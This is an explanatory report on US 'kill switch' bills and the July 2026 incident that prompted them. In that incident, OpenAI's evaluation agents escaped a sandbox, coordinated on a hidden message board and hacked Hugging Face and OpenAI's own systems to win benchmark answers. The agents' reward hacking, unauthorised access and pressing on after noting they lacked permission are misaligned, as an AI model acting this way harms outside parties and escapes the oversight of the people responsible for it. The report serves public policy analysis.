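# Senator John Kennedy's AI kill switch bill

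## The events that alarmed Congress in the summer of 2026

In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a shutdown mechanism that its developer controls. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which needs no recorded vote if no senator objects. Senator Rand Paul objected. Supporters and critics disagree about whether such a mechanism can work, which systems should have one, and who should decide to use it.

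Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, and developers usually train them with very large amounts of computing. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. A developer that keeps the weights to itself and sells access over the internet can stop inference by shutting down its own machines. Some developers instead publish the weights, making the model "open-weight". Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and the developer cannot shut it down.

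An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, such as writing and running code, searching the web or logging in to a service. A plain chatbot only answers questions. A kill switch is a technical and organisational means of stopping an AI system quickly, and the bills before Congress would make it a legal duty to keep one working. The organisational part requires somebody to notice that a system is misbehaving, work out whose system it is, and have the authority to stop it. For ten days in July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had the authority to stop a misbehaving system but had not noticed the misbehaviour or worked out that the system was its own.

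### The Hugging Face incident

The events began when OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It used a benchmark named ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, the "flag". To find the limits of the models' ability, the company ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. It contained them in a sandbox, a set of isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet. In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) named one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released that month. It described another, which caused most of the damage, only as a more capable pre-release model. A week later it added that this second model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release.

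OpenAI published a much fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone. On May 12, during a training run, one of them left a note in shared software asking the others for a missing file. Over the following weeks, agents turned that software into a message board where they traded discoveries, including ways to get onto the internet. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and agents on the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that on-call staff traced the activity to the message board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

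On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage in the shared software. The security team fixed one known vulnerability, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system. The rebuild unintentionally erased the board, and testing resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand the significance of agents communicating with one another. By July 8 the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

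Agents that were stuck on their tasks then looked for the answers elsewhere. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might hold the solutions to ExploitGym. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack from July 9 to July 13. OpenAI gives a more detailed chronology. On July 9, an agent took over an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and agents later used it as a base. The next day, an agent collected Hugging Face login credentials that were exposed on the public internet, and on July 11 agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

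According to Sabin's summary of OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories, credentials and some internal data. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a dataset that anyone could read. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. It found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering would have been the worst outcome for the company because other developers build on those files.

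Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had closed the security holes and told law enforcement. It knew that the attacker was an autonomous system of AI agents, but not whose system it was. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models (Anthropic's, as Forlini later reported), but the models refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. Being able to run an open-weight model this way puts it beyond its developer's control, but it also made GLM-5.2 useful to the defenders.

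OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the attack before it knew of its own part in it. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, records that on July 16 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, where the staff found Hugging Face credentials. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realized that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

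The alert that set off the real investigation came nearly eight weeks after the first sighting in May and ten days after the first break-in at an outside company. During that time, starting on July 13, the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal systems, gained administrator access to a research cluster and were able to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data.

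OpenAI attributes the agents' break-in to reward hacking, which means reaching a high score by a route that the developers did not intend. Training had encouraged this, because in some runs agents earned a reward for tampering with their surroundings to get an answer. The test also encouraged it. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the correct flag, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

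The agents' conduct varied. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, pointed out that the agent ran every destructive command to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that they were attacking an outside company without permission, but continued. One paused over this until another agent posted "GO" on the board. Others declined to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. The incident is therefore rather weak evidence of an AI with ambitions of its own, and much stronger evidence that capable agents with a hard task and no supervision can break into other people's computers to finish it.

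OpenAI was already running monitors on much of its other research that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, but it had not extended them to these evaluations. OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's wider findings, and two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour.

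Two moments matter most to the argument over a kill switch. On June 27, people at OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation but decided they didn't need to. On July 19 they began stopping it, and OpenAI's account mentions no difficulty in doing so. The company had not understood earlier that there was a problem it needed to stop, and it has since written new rules on when staff must pause a run. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and held back its largest planned training run while it tightened its safeguards.

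### What came out afterwards

In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them, as early as May 13, to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026). He and others who reviewed the evidence thought it looked like an attempt to map the network for ways in. They found no sign that the attempt had succeeded, and neither they nor OpenAI found a connection to the July attack.

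OpenAI answered that it had disclosed the May 13 event in its technical report. The researchers object that the report described the theft of one user's credential to reach a biology-related file but left out the probing. The sixteen-entry timeline in OpenAI's August post has no entry for that date. Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching this behaviour in May could have prevented the larger incident. That is possible, but OpenAI saw warning signs in late May and again in June and let the work continue both times, so it could easily have done the same after an earlier warning. Claims Journal published the story on September 17, a day after Kennedy's request in the Senate, so the story probably played no part in it.

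The same Reuters report describes other activity that outside researchers have linked to OpenAI's agents, on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case said that OpenAI's employees learned their AI was responsible only after an AI safety group, the Nightingale Collective, had found the activity. Sabin notes that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. These later findings weaken the case that the July attack was an isolated event. They also raised the question, which some lawmakers took up, of whether anyone yet knew the full extent of what the agents had done.

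Congress acted before most of this was public. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach as an example of what they feared. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the draft of their bill is dated July 13. At that point, Hugging Face had not told anyone outside the company about the intrusion. The idea was therefore already in circulation when the breach gave the House bill its best example. In August, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI.

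### Warnings from inside the industry

On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2. The signatories included senior figures from competing companies, such as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI.

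The signatories wrote about the automation of AI research. If AI helps build better AI, which in turn helps build even better AI (recursive self-improvement), progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They thought society might need more time, and that no company or country would slow down alone while its rivals kept going. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

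The letter asked for less than some of the coverage suggested. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, the head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories. He said they did not want a pause, only the option of one, with a third party able to verify that everybody was keeping to it. Nolan places the letter in the wake of the Hugging Face breach, and the timing is suggestive, but the letter does not mention the breach or request a kill switch. The government had also already intervened before the letter appeared. In June, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, the US rules that restrict giving certain technology to foreigners.

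On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, two colleagues who led safety research teams at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for ensuring that a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field, would act as its developers intend. Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

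VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, concede that outsiders cannot validate such warnings. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and the posts give no checkable calculation. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour the leading companies. This criticism doesn't fit Coxon well, since Coxon had just quit. It is also stronger against the companies than against their researchers. VandeHei and Allen had been talking to dozens of insiders for months and found them increasingly frightened in private as well. These insiders also see models that the public has not seen, which gives legislators a reason to listen to them but prevents outsiders from checking their claims.

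*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI researchers supported Coxon's warning but the Pentagon rejected it. President Trump said "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

On Saturday, September 12, the heads of the companies joined in, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued for slower development of new models and warned that rogue agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps in as little as six months. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer formerly known as xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman, the chief executive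 of OpenAI, agreed at 12:30 p.m. By evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, had endorsed the essay's direction but noted that the details still needed work.

The four had not agreed on the main details, which were what "slow" meant and what oversight they would accept. David Sacks, a former Trump official and a prominent figure in Silicon Valley, objected that a slowdown would let China catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the call for a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Amodei had already granted part of the point about China. He had argued that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese developers allowed, and that slowing further would create a serious security risk.

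Slowing development, which affects what models are built and when, is also a different remedy from a kill switch, which stops a system already running. In Berkowitz's account, none of the four asked Congress for a kill switch. But their statements made it harder for a senator to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, and they came four days before Kennedy went to the Senate floor.

They also came 52 days before the midterm elections. Berkowitz describes legislators who had suddenly realised that they could gain politically by cracking down on AI, some of them begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the chamber in session. Polls added to this incentive. Politico ran one in September on the prospect of AI destroying humanity, and the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours stricter AI rules, has put support for a guaranteed shutdown capability at 86%. Fear of extinction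 does not necessarily mean support for a particular bill, and the 86% figure calls for some caution for reasons beyond who published it. Asking about a guaranteed shutdown assumes that the mechanism would work, and a respondent who hears nothing about cost has little reason to oppose it.

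## Kennedy's bill and how the Senate blocked it

### What the bill would require

Kennedy said the AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone who is going to "sell an advanced AI model in the United States of America" to give it a kill switch. The quotation appears in The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), an Anadolu Agency story that draws on reporting by The Hill, a newspaper covering Congress. The known details of the bill come from press accounts, most of which repeat Kennedy's own description. The legal text could be narrower or broader than he described.

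The bill would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*. Everett and Gold (2026), who spoke to Kennedy, reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that companies would control the switch and the government would not. The Express Tribune also reported that the company that developed the system would decide whether to activate the switch.

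The accounts differ on which models the bill covers. Kennedy's quoted words are "advanced AI model", which could include the main products of every large developer. Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, a Turkish-language story that also relies on The Hill, describes a duty on companies that make superintelligent models. No model on sale in September 2026 was clearly superintelligent, so a bill with that limit might have applied to nobody at first. The broader reading is more likely because Kennedy's own words are better evidence than a paraphrase in another language. But "advanced" has no agreed technical meaning, and the coverage mentions no threshold, such as an amount of computing used in training, for deciding whether a model counts.

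Read literally, Kennedy's word "sell" would also exclude the research prototype that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was not selling it. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market and could have fallen under the duty. A senator describing a bill aloud chooses words less carefully than the person drafting it, so the text may well cover models that a company runs only in-house. If it doesn't, the bill would not apply at the stage of development where the summer's trouble began.

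Reporters gave no number for Kennedy's bill and named no cosponsors. They mentioned no deadline for installing the switch, no agency to check it and no penalty for a company without one. The House bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a number (H.R. 9917) and a published text.

Kennedy's bill could change a lot or almost nothing, depending on those missing details. If it only requires developers to have some way to stop their models, a company that keeps its weights private could comply immediately with the controls it already has. The requirement would be much more demanding if the company had to show in regular tests that it could find and stop every running copy within a set time. Someone would then have to set the time limit, monitor the tests and penalize failures. An agency could do this without controlling the switch itself, which Kennedy does not want the government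 to do, but there is no report that the bill gives an agency that role.

### The case for a switch that companies hold

Kennedy starts from the principle that people must always be able to shut down an AI system that becomes uncontrollable. He warned that recursive self-improvement could, in the worst case, produce a model that operates beyond effective human control.

That worst case explains why he wanted a law before anything like it had happened. If each generation of models arrives faster than the last, developers have less time to examine each one before they use it to build the next. A company that waited for clear proof of danger might find its model already too capable to stop easily, so it would have to build and test the means of stopping it while its models were still manageable. Making the switch a condition of sale would force every company to do this, including one tempted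 to skip the work because its rivals had.

This argument does not require the worst case to be likely. A senator who puts the chance of losing control of an AI at one in a thousand could still support the bill if the switch costs little and has a reasonable chance of working. Both conditions are open to dispute. The cost depends heavily on how many products the bill covers, and the switch's effectiveness is most doubtful in the situation Kennedy fears, where a developer has lost control of its model. The argument is stronger for less extreme failures, in which a system does harm but does not resist being shut down.

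Kennedy wanted to "strike a balance between innovation and public safety", and leaving the switch with the company fits that aim. The developer knows where its model is running and what will break if it stops. Its engineers can act within minutes, without first convincing an official who has never seen the system. The arrangement also gives the government no new power to turn off a private company's product, which removes one reason for a Republican to vote against the bill.

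But Kennedy's bill, as the press describes it, would require companies to have a switch, not to use it, so OpenAI could still have let its evaluation continue on June 27. A company also has reasons to hesitate that a regulator does not, since shutting down a popular model cuts off paying customers and may send them to a competitor. A company-held switch therefore helps most when a developer wants to stop its system and otherwise couldn't, and less when the developer has not noticed the problem or hopes it will pass.

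Other backers of a shutdown requirement agree with Kennedy more about who should build the switch than about who should control it. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. That requirement is close to Kennedy's whole proposal, but the House bill would also let the government order a shutdown. Press accounts of Kennedy's bill mention only a shutdown. Under the House bill, a company could first try throttling a model, meaning slowing it down or limiting its use, before cutting off every customer.

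Some people in the industry expected a requirement of this sort. That September, the headline of a separate Anadolu Agency story reported that an unnamed co-founder of Anthropic had suggested an emergency shutdown button could become mandatory. The suggestion was not necessarily an endorsement, and the headline leaves open whether the company or the government would control the button. Still, Anthropic would be among the first companies covered by such a law, and if one of its founders was publicly discussing a mandatory button, critics of the industry were no longer the only people taking the idea seriously.

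Kennedy's last argument was that his idea was doable in the near term. Yet he told Everett and Gold that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections on November 3, and probably also during the lame duck, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress in January. The two statements are consistent only if he was contrasting a broad AI law with a single requirement that senators could understand in a minute. If so, the lack of detail was partly deliberate, since every extra clause would give someone another reason to object.

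The record of other AI bills gives this reasoning some support. The Center Square, a news service, reported in 2026 that no federal framework for AI had got out of committee in either chamber, although the White House had proposed a blueprint in March. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* records that the committee approved a narrower bill, which would make AI companies offer family accounts through which parents could control their children's use of chatbots. That bill is much more detailed than a one-sentence mandate. It specifies which settings companies must use by default and what content they must try to prevent, so its narrow subject seems to have helped it more than brevity did.

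### How one senator stopped it

A Senate bill normally goes first to a committee, which can hold hearings, amend it and send it back to the full Senate. It then waits on a calendar until the Senate agrees to take it up, usually at the majority leader's request. Senators may debate it at length, and ending the debate generally takes 60 of the 100 votes. The Senate votes on the bill itself only after debate ends, and a simple majority is enough to pass it.

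Unanimous consent lets the Senate skip some or all of these steps. Party leaders' offices often ask senators in advance whether they would object, and a senator who tells them yes is said to place a hold. On the floor, the senator in charge of the bill then asks for consent, often in a single request to release the bill from its committee, take it up and treat it as passed. If nobody objects, the presiding officer announces that the Senate has agreed, without a roll call.

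The Congressional Record, the official transcript of proceedings, has an example from 2026 involving a resolution against clemency for Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The clerk read the title, and since nobody objected, the Senate released the resolution from committee and began to consider it. Senator Jacky Rosen asked the Senate to agree to the resolution and its preamble, and it did so when the presiding officer replied, "Without objection, it is so ordered."

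A senator with doubts can "reserve the right to object", which gives time to explain them or to bargain. The senator can also offer to let the request through if its sponsor changes it. If the sponsor refuses and the senator then objects, the request fails at once, however many senators support it. Granting the request would require every senator to give up the protection of the ordinary rules, and a majority can't do that for a colleague.

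Kennedy's attempt followed this pattern. Stanciuc reported on Tuesday, September 15, that Kennedy planned to introduce the measure the next day. Everett and Gold reported at 4:54 a.m. Eastern time on Wednesday that he would seek unanimous consent. Kennedy told them he wasn't sure whether anyone would object, which suggests that not all 99 of his colleagues had assured him they wouldn't.

Paul objected, saying that Congress should understand the technology better first. According to Anadolu Agency, he asked Kennedy to amend the proposal to create a bipartisan committee that would study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would mean more delay, and his own request failed. The Washington Examiner reported the outcome at 7:18 p.m. in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026), less than two days after Stanciuc's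 story.

If Kennedy introduced the bill on the day he asked for unanimous consent, as Stanciuc's report implies, no committee can have examined it first. Unanimous consent doesn't require committee review, but bills that pass this way have often had it. According to LegiList, a site that tracks legislation, one bill that the Senate passed by unanimous consent on April 29, 2026, had gone to the Commerce Committee on October 6, 2025. The committee voted to approve an amended version two weeks later, and the bill reached the Senate calendar in February. Senators therefore had more than six months to find faults in it and negotiate changes before the request for consent. Kennedy was asking them to accept a new duty on a major industry with almost no notice, so at least one objection was likely.

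"The Senate blocked the bill" is therefore shorthand for one senator, Paul, declining to waive the rules. The 98 senators other than Paul and Kennedy did not have to take a position, so the episode does not show how much support the bill had. It may have had a majority, though it may also have had several opponents who were glad to let Paul object.

Paul has used this power against other bills too. On April 29, a colleague complained on the Senate floor that Paul alone was holding up a measure nicknamed the "Spy Fridge" bill, which the other ninety-nine senators supported, according to a transcript published by congress.wiki (2026). The colleague offered to drop his own objection to a bill of Paul's, about a Boys & Girls Club in Paducah, Kentucky, if Paul lifted his hold. Charles (2026) reported for the conservative site Townhall, in *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track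 Federal Online Censorship Legislation*, that Paul prevented senators from fast-tracking the Kids Online Safety Act less than three weeks after stopping Kennedy. Kennedy could repeat his request on any day the Senate is sitting, but he would probably get the same answer unless he narrowed the bill or offered something in return.

### The routes that remained

Paul's objection ended the request, but the bill is still pending. Kennedy could take it through a committee, where members could add the definitions, deadlines and penalties missing from press accounts of the bill. The choice of committee might matter. The Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, has already approved one AI bill. But the House kill switch bill amends the Homeland Security Act, and a Senate bill written the same way could go to the homeland security committee, which Paul chairs.

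Kennedy could also seek a recorded vote, with or without a committee's approval. Paul could then no longer stop the bill alone, although he could still use up the Senate's time. Kennedy would need 60 votes to end debate, including a good number of Democrats even if every other Republican supported him. He would also need the majority leader to give the bill several days of floor time, which may be harder to get than the votes.

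Senators also attach proposals to larger bills that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. In 2025, Cruz put a measure to discourage states from regulating AI into the budget bill, and Senator Marsha Blackburn offered an amendment to remove it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the amendment passed 99–1, with Cruz voting to remove his own proposal and Senator Thom Tillis casting the only "no". Tillis's vote did not change the result, but his objection would have stopped the amendment if Blackburn had needed unanimous consent. The vote showed that almost the whole Senate could agree on a question about AI when it had to vote on one, although removing a rule is easier than writing one.

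Each of these routes would only get the bill through the Senate. The House would also have to pass the same text before it could go to the president. President Trump was not an obvious supporter. Anadolu Agency reported that his administration preferred encouraging innovation to adopting rules that would slow AI down, and that Trump had dismissed talk of the technology getting out of control as a sick conspiracy. He had also argued that slowing down would help China. That argument is weaker against Kennedy's bill, which would let companies build whatever they liked as long as they could turn it off. Trump's dismissal of the danger is a bigger obstacle, because that danger was Kennedy's whole reason for the bill.

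### Prospects and present status

Few senators expected any AI bill to pass soon. Stanciuc recounts that members of both parties told the Associated Press so that week. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished business that included election security and a budget, then asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment".

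The obstacle Scott described, the calendar, would ease after the election, while Warner's would last until something worse happened. Kennedy described a third in Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), saying there was "no appetite in my caucus" for doing anything about AI. If he was right, Paul's objection mattered less than it seemed, because Republican leaders who didn't want AI rules would be unlikely to give the bill floor time. Kennedy had an interest in blaming his colleagues after a defeat, but he had been nearly as pessimistic about AI legislation in general before it.

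*Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that Democrats generally favour heavier regulation than Republicans, but that members of both parties disagree among themselves. Kennedy and Paul, for example, are both Republicans. On the day of Kennedy's request, Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence outright, was due to host a briefing with AI researchers, and Senator Josh Hawley, another Republican, already had his own bipartisan safety bill. Senators who wanted to act on AI thus had several bills to choose from, and the lack of agreement among them gave others an argument for waiting.

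Fox News reported that Congress had passed no guardrails on AI development in the three years since Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, brought lawmakers and technology executives together to sketch a plan for AI. By September 2026, the industry's position had changed. Rahm Emanuel, who was President Obama's chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never before had an industry or a chief executive ask for regulation.

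*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) cites Politico's September poll, in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity and half wanted development paused. But when the article came out on October 20, five weeks after Kennedy's attempt, Frazier and Klaassen still found it unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Kennedy had chosen the companies to trigger it, though accounts of his bill give the least detail on the other two questions.

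News coverage of the bill appears to stop in September. There is no report of a committee hearing, a vote or a second request for unanimous consent, and it is unclear whether Kennedy has pursued the bill in private since the midterms. By early December 2026, only the lame-duck session of the 119th Congress remained, and Kennedy had thought an AI law unlikely during it. If the AI Emergency Button Act does not become law before that Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire, and Kennedy would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

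## The House bill that lets the government order a shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give developers much the same basic duty as Kennedy's bill, but it would also let the secretary of homeland security order a company to use its switch. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, nearly eight weeks before Kennedy went to the Senate floor. Its text is public and specifies many details that press accounts of Kennedy's bill leave unclear.

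### What a developer would have to maintain

The U.S. Congress draft, dated July 13, would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that defends federal computer networks and helps companies protect theirs. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, CISA would have to write rules for the largest developers, which the draft defines by what a system cost to train and how much it earns. Each of them would need the technical ability to do four things:

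- stop inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the secretary has identified as risky;
- shut the system down.

The draft does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. A shutdown presumably goes further, for instance by also stopping the software that lets an agent act on the model's output.

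Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement lists throttling among the abilities developers would have to maintain. The draft only requires the secretary to consider mandating it, as part of a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. The framework's milder measures include slowing inference, cutting the system's computing power and disabling a single capability. Another is moving operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version, which could keep a hospital from losing its software altogether. The secretary would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. But CISA could decide against the framework, and a company could then comply without being able to slow a model down.

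The draft also sets no time limit for a shutdown and doesn't require companies to rehearse one, although Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes a requirement that companies be able to power off their systems immediately. CISA could add both requirements in its rules. It would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but those are due 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rules are due, so companies might have to build their switches before seeing the government's advice on how to do it.

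### What counts as an incident

The government's power to order a shutdown depends on a "covered incident". Outside of testing, any of these events would qualify:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
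- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Most of these require no actual harm. The draft's examples of loss of control are serious: a system disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions, subverts a monitor or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarised the definition as a risky action that the developer did not intend. But the definition does not require the unintended goal to be risky, and its examples do not limit it because they follow the word "including".

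Taken literally, the draft would apply to a coding agent that rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the program, a common and usually harmless kind of reward hacking. A developer that reported every such case would overwhelm CISA. The agency would probably settle on a narrower reading, but the draft contains little guidance on what that reading should be.

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Non-public information in the report would be exempt from federal and state freedom-of-information laws. That should make companies more candid, but the public might never hear of an incident unless the company or the government chose to disclose it. Lieu's announcement promises incident reports "so we actually learn from failures", but in practice it would mostly be the government that learns from them.

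### The order and the penalties

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, then determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and it could require any of the four actions that companies must be able to take.

Supporters have described a broader power than this. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The draft mentions credible risk only in the graduated framework, which concerns the abilities companies maintain. A secretary who only expected an incident could not issue an order. The loose definition of loss of control makes this less of a problem, because a model that has begun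 to pursue an unintended goal has already caused a covered incident, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

In an August op-ed, *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu (2026) summarized the approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." The draft has no such sequence, so a secretary who judged an incident grave enough could begin with a full shutdown.

A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. With the weights, investigators could rerun the model under controlled conditions to try to reproduce the behaviour, and the company would keep its product in case the government later allowed it back. The company would also have to warn operators and users, as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would check this through an audit, an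 inspection or another forensic review. The secretary would have to report the order to Congress, but the draft sets no deadline for that report and no expiry date for the order.

The company would have 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, and the order would remain in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to decide, and the petition would count as refused if there was no answer by then. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, apparently without waiting for the secretary's answer. An order that paused on appeal would be of little use in an emergency, but keeping it in force means that a company with a good case could lose a week of business before the secretary had to respond.

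After notice and a hearing, CISA could fine a company up to $2 million a day for violations such as having no switch, and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that kept its model running for ten days after receiving a shutdown order could therefore be fined up to $200 million. If it petitioned at the end of the second day and the secretary took the full five days to refuse, the maximum would already be $140 million when the refusal arrived. If the company never had a working switch, CISA could probably add up to $20 million.

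For a company that barely meets the bill's $500 million revenue threshold, $200 million would be two-fifths of a year's revenue from the system. A much larger company might tolerate that. At $20 million a day, the fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company earning more than that from the model would lose more revenue by obeying the order than it would pay for ignoring it. But the secretary could also refer the matter to the attorney general, who could ask a federal court for its own order, and executives who ignored that order would risk being held in contempt.

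Another clause in the draft could spare a company any penalty. It says a technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This would not excuse deliberate defiance, but a company might owe nothing if its switch failed when the order came and engineers took ten days to repair it. That leniency makes sense for a late report or a faulty log, but much less for a failed shutdown, which the law is supposed to prevent.

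### The case its supporters make

The sponsors mainly argue that no law requires a developer to be able to stop its own system. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, said in Lieu's announcement that "no law guarantees" a leading developer could halt a model that malfunctioned or escaped its control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that, without a federal framework, AI was subject only to state laws and general statutes.

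Steinhauser describes a legal gap, which doesn't mean developers are unable to stop their models. OpenAI reported no trouble stopping its agents in July once it understood what they were doing. The duty would matter more for a company that let its controls decay, or that built a product so widely distributed that nobody could switch all of it off.

Lieu's other main argument is that the government lacks the right tools. On June 12 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu calls this improvising with "a blunt trade instrument" and objects that Washington had no options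 between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

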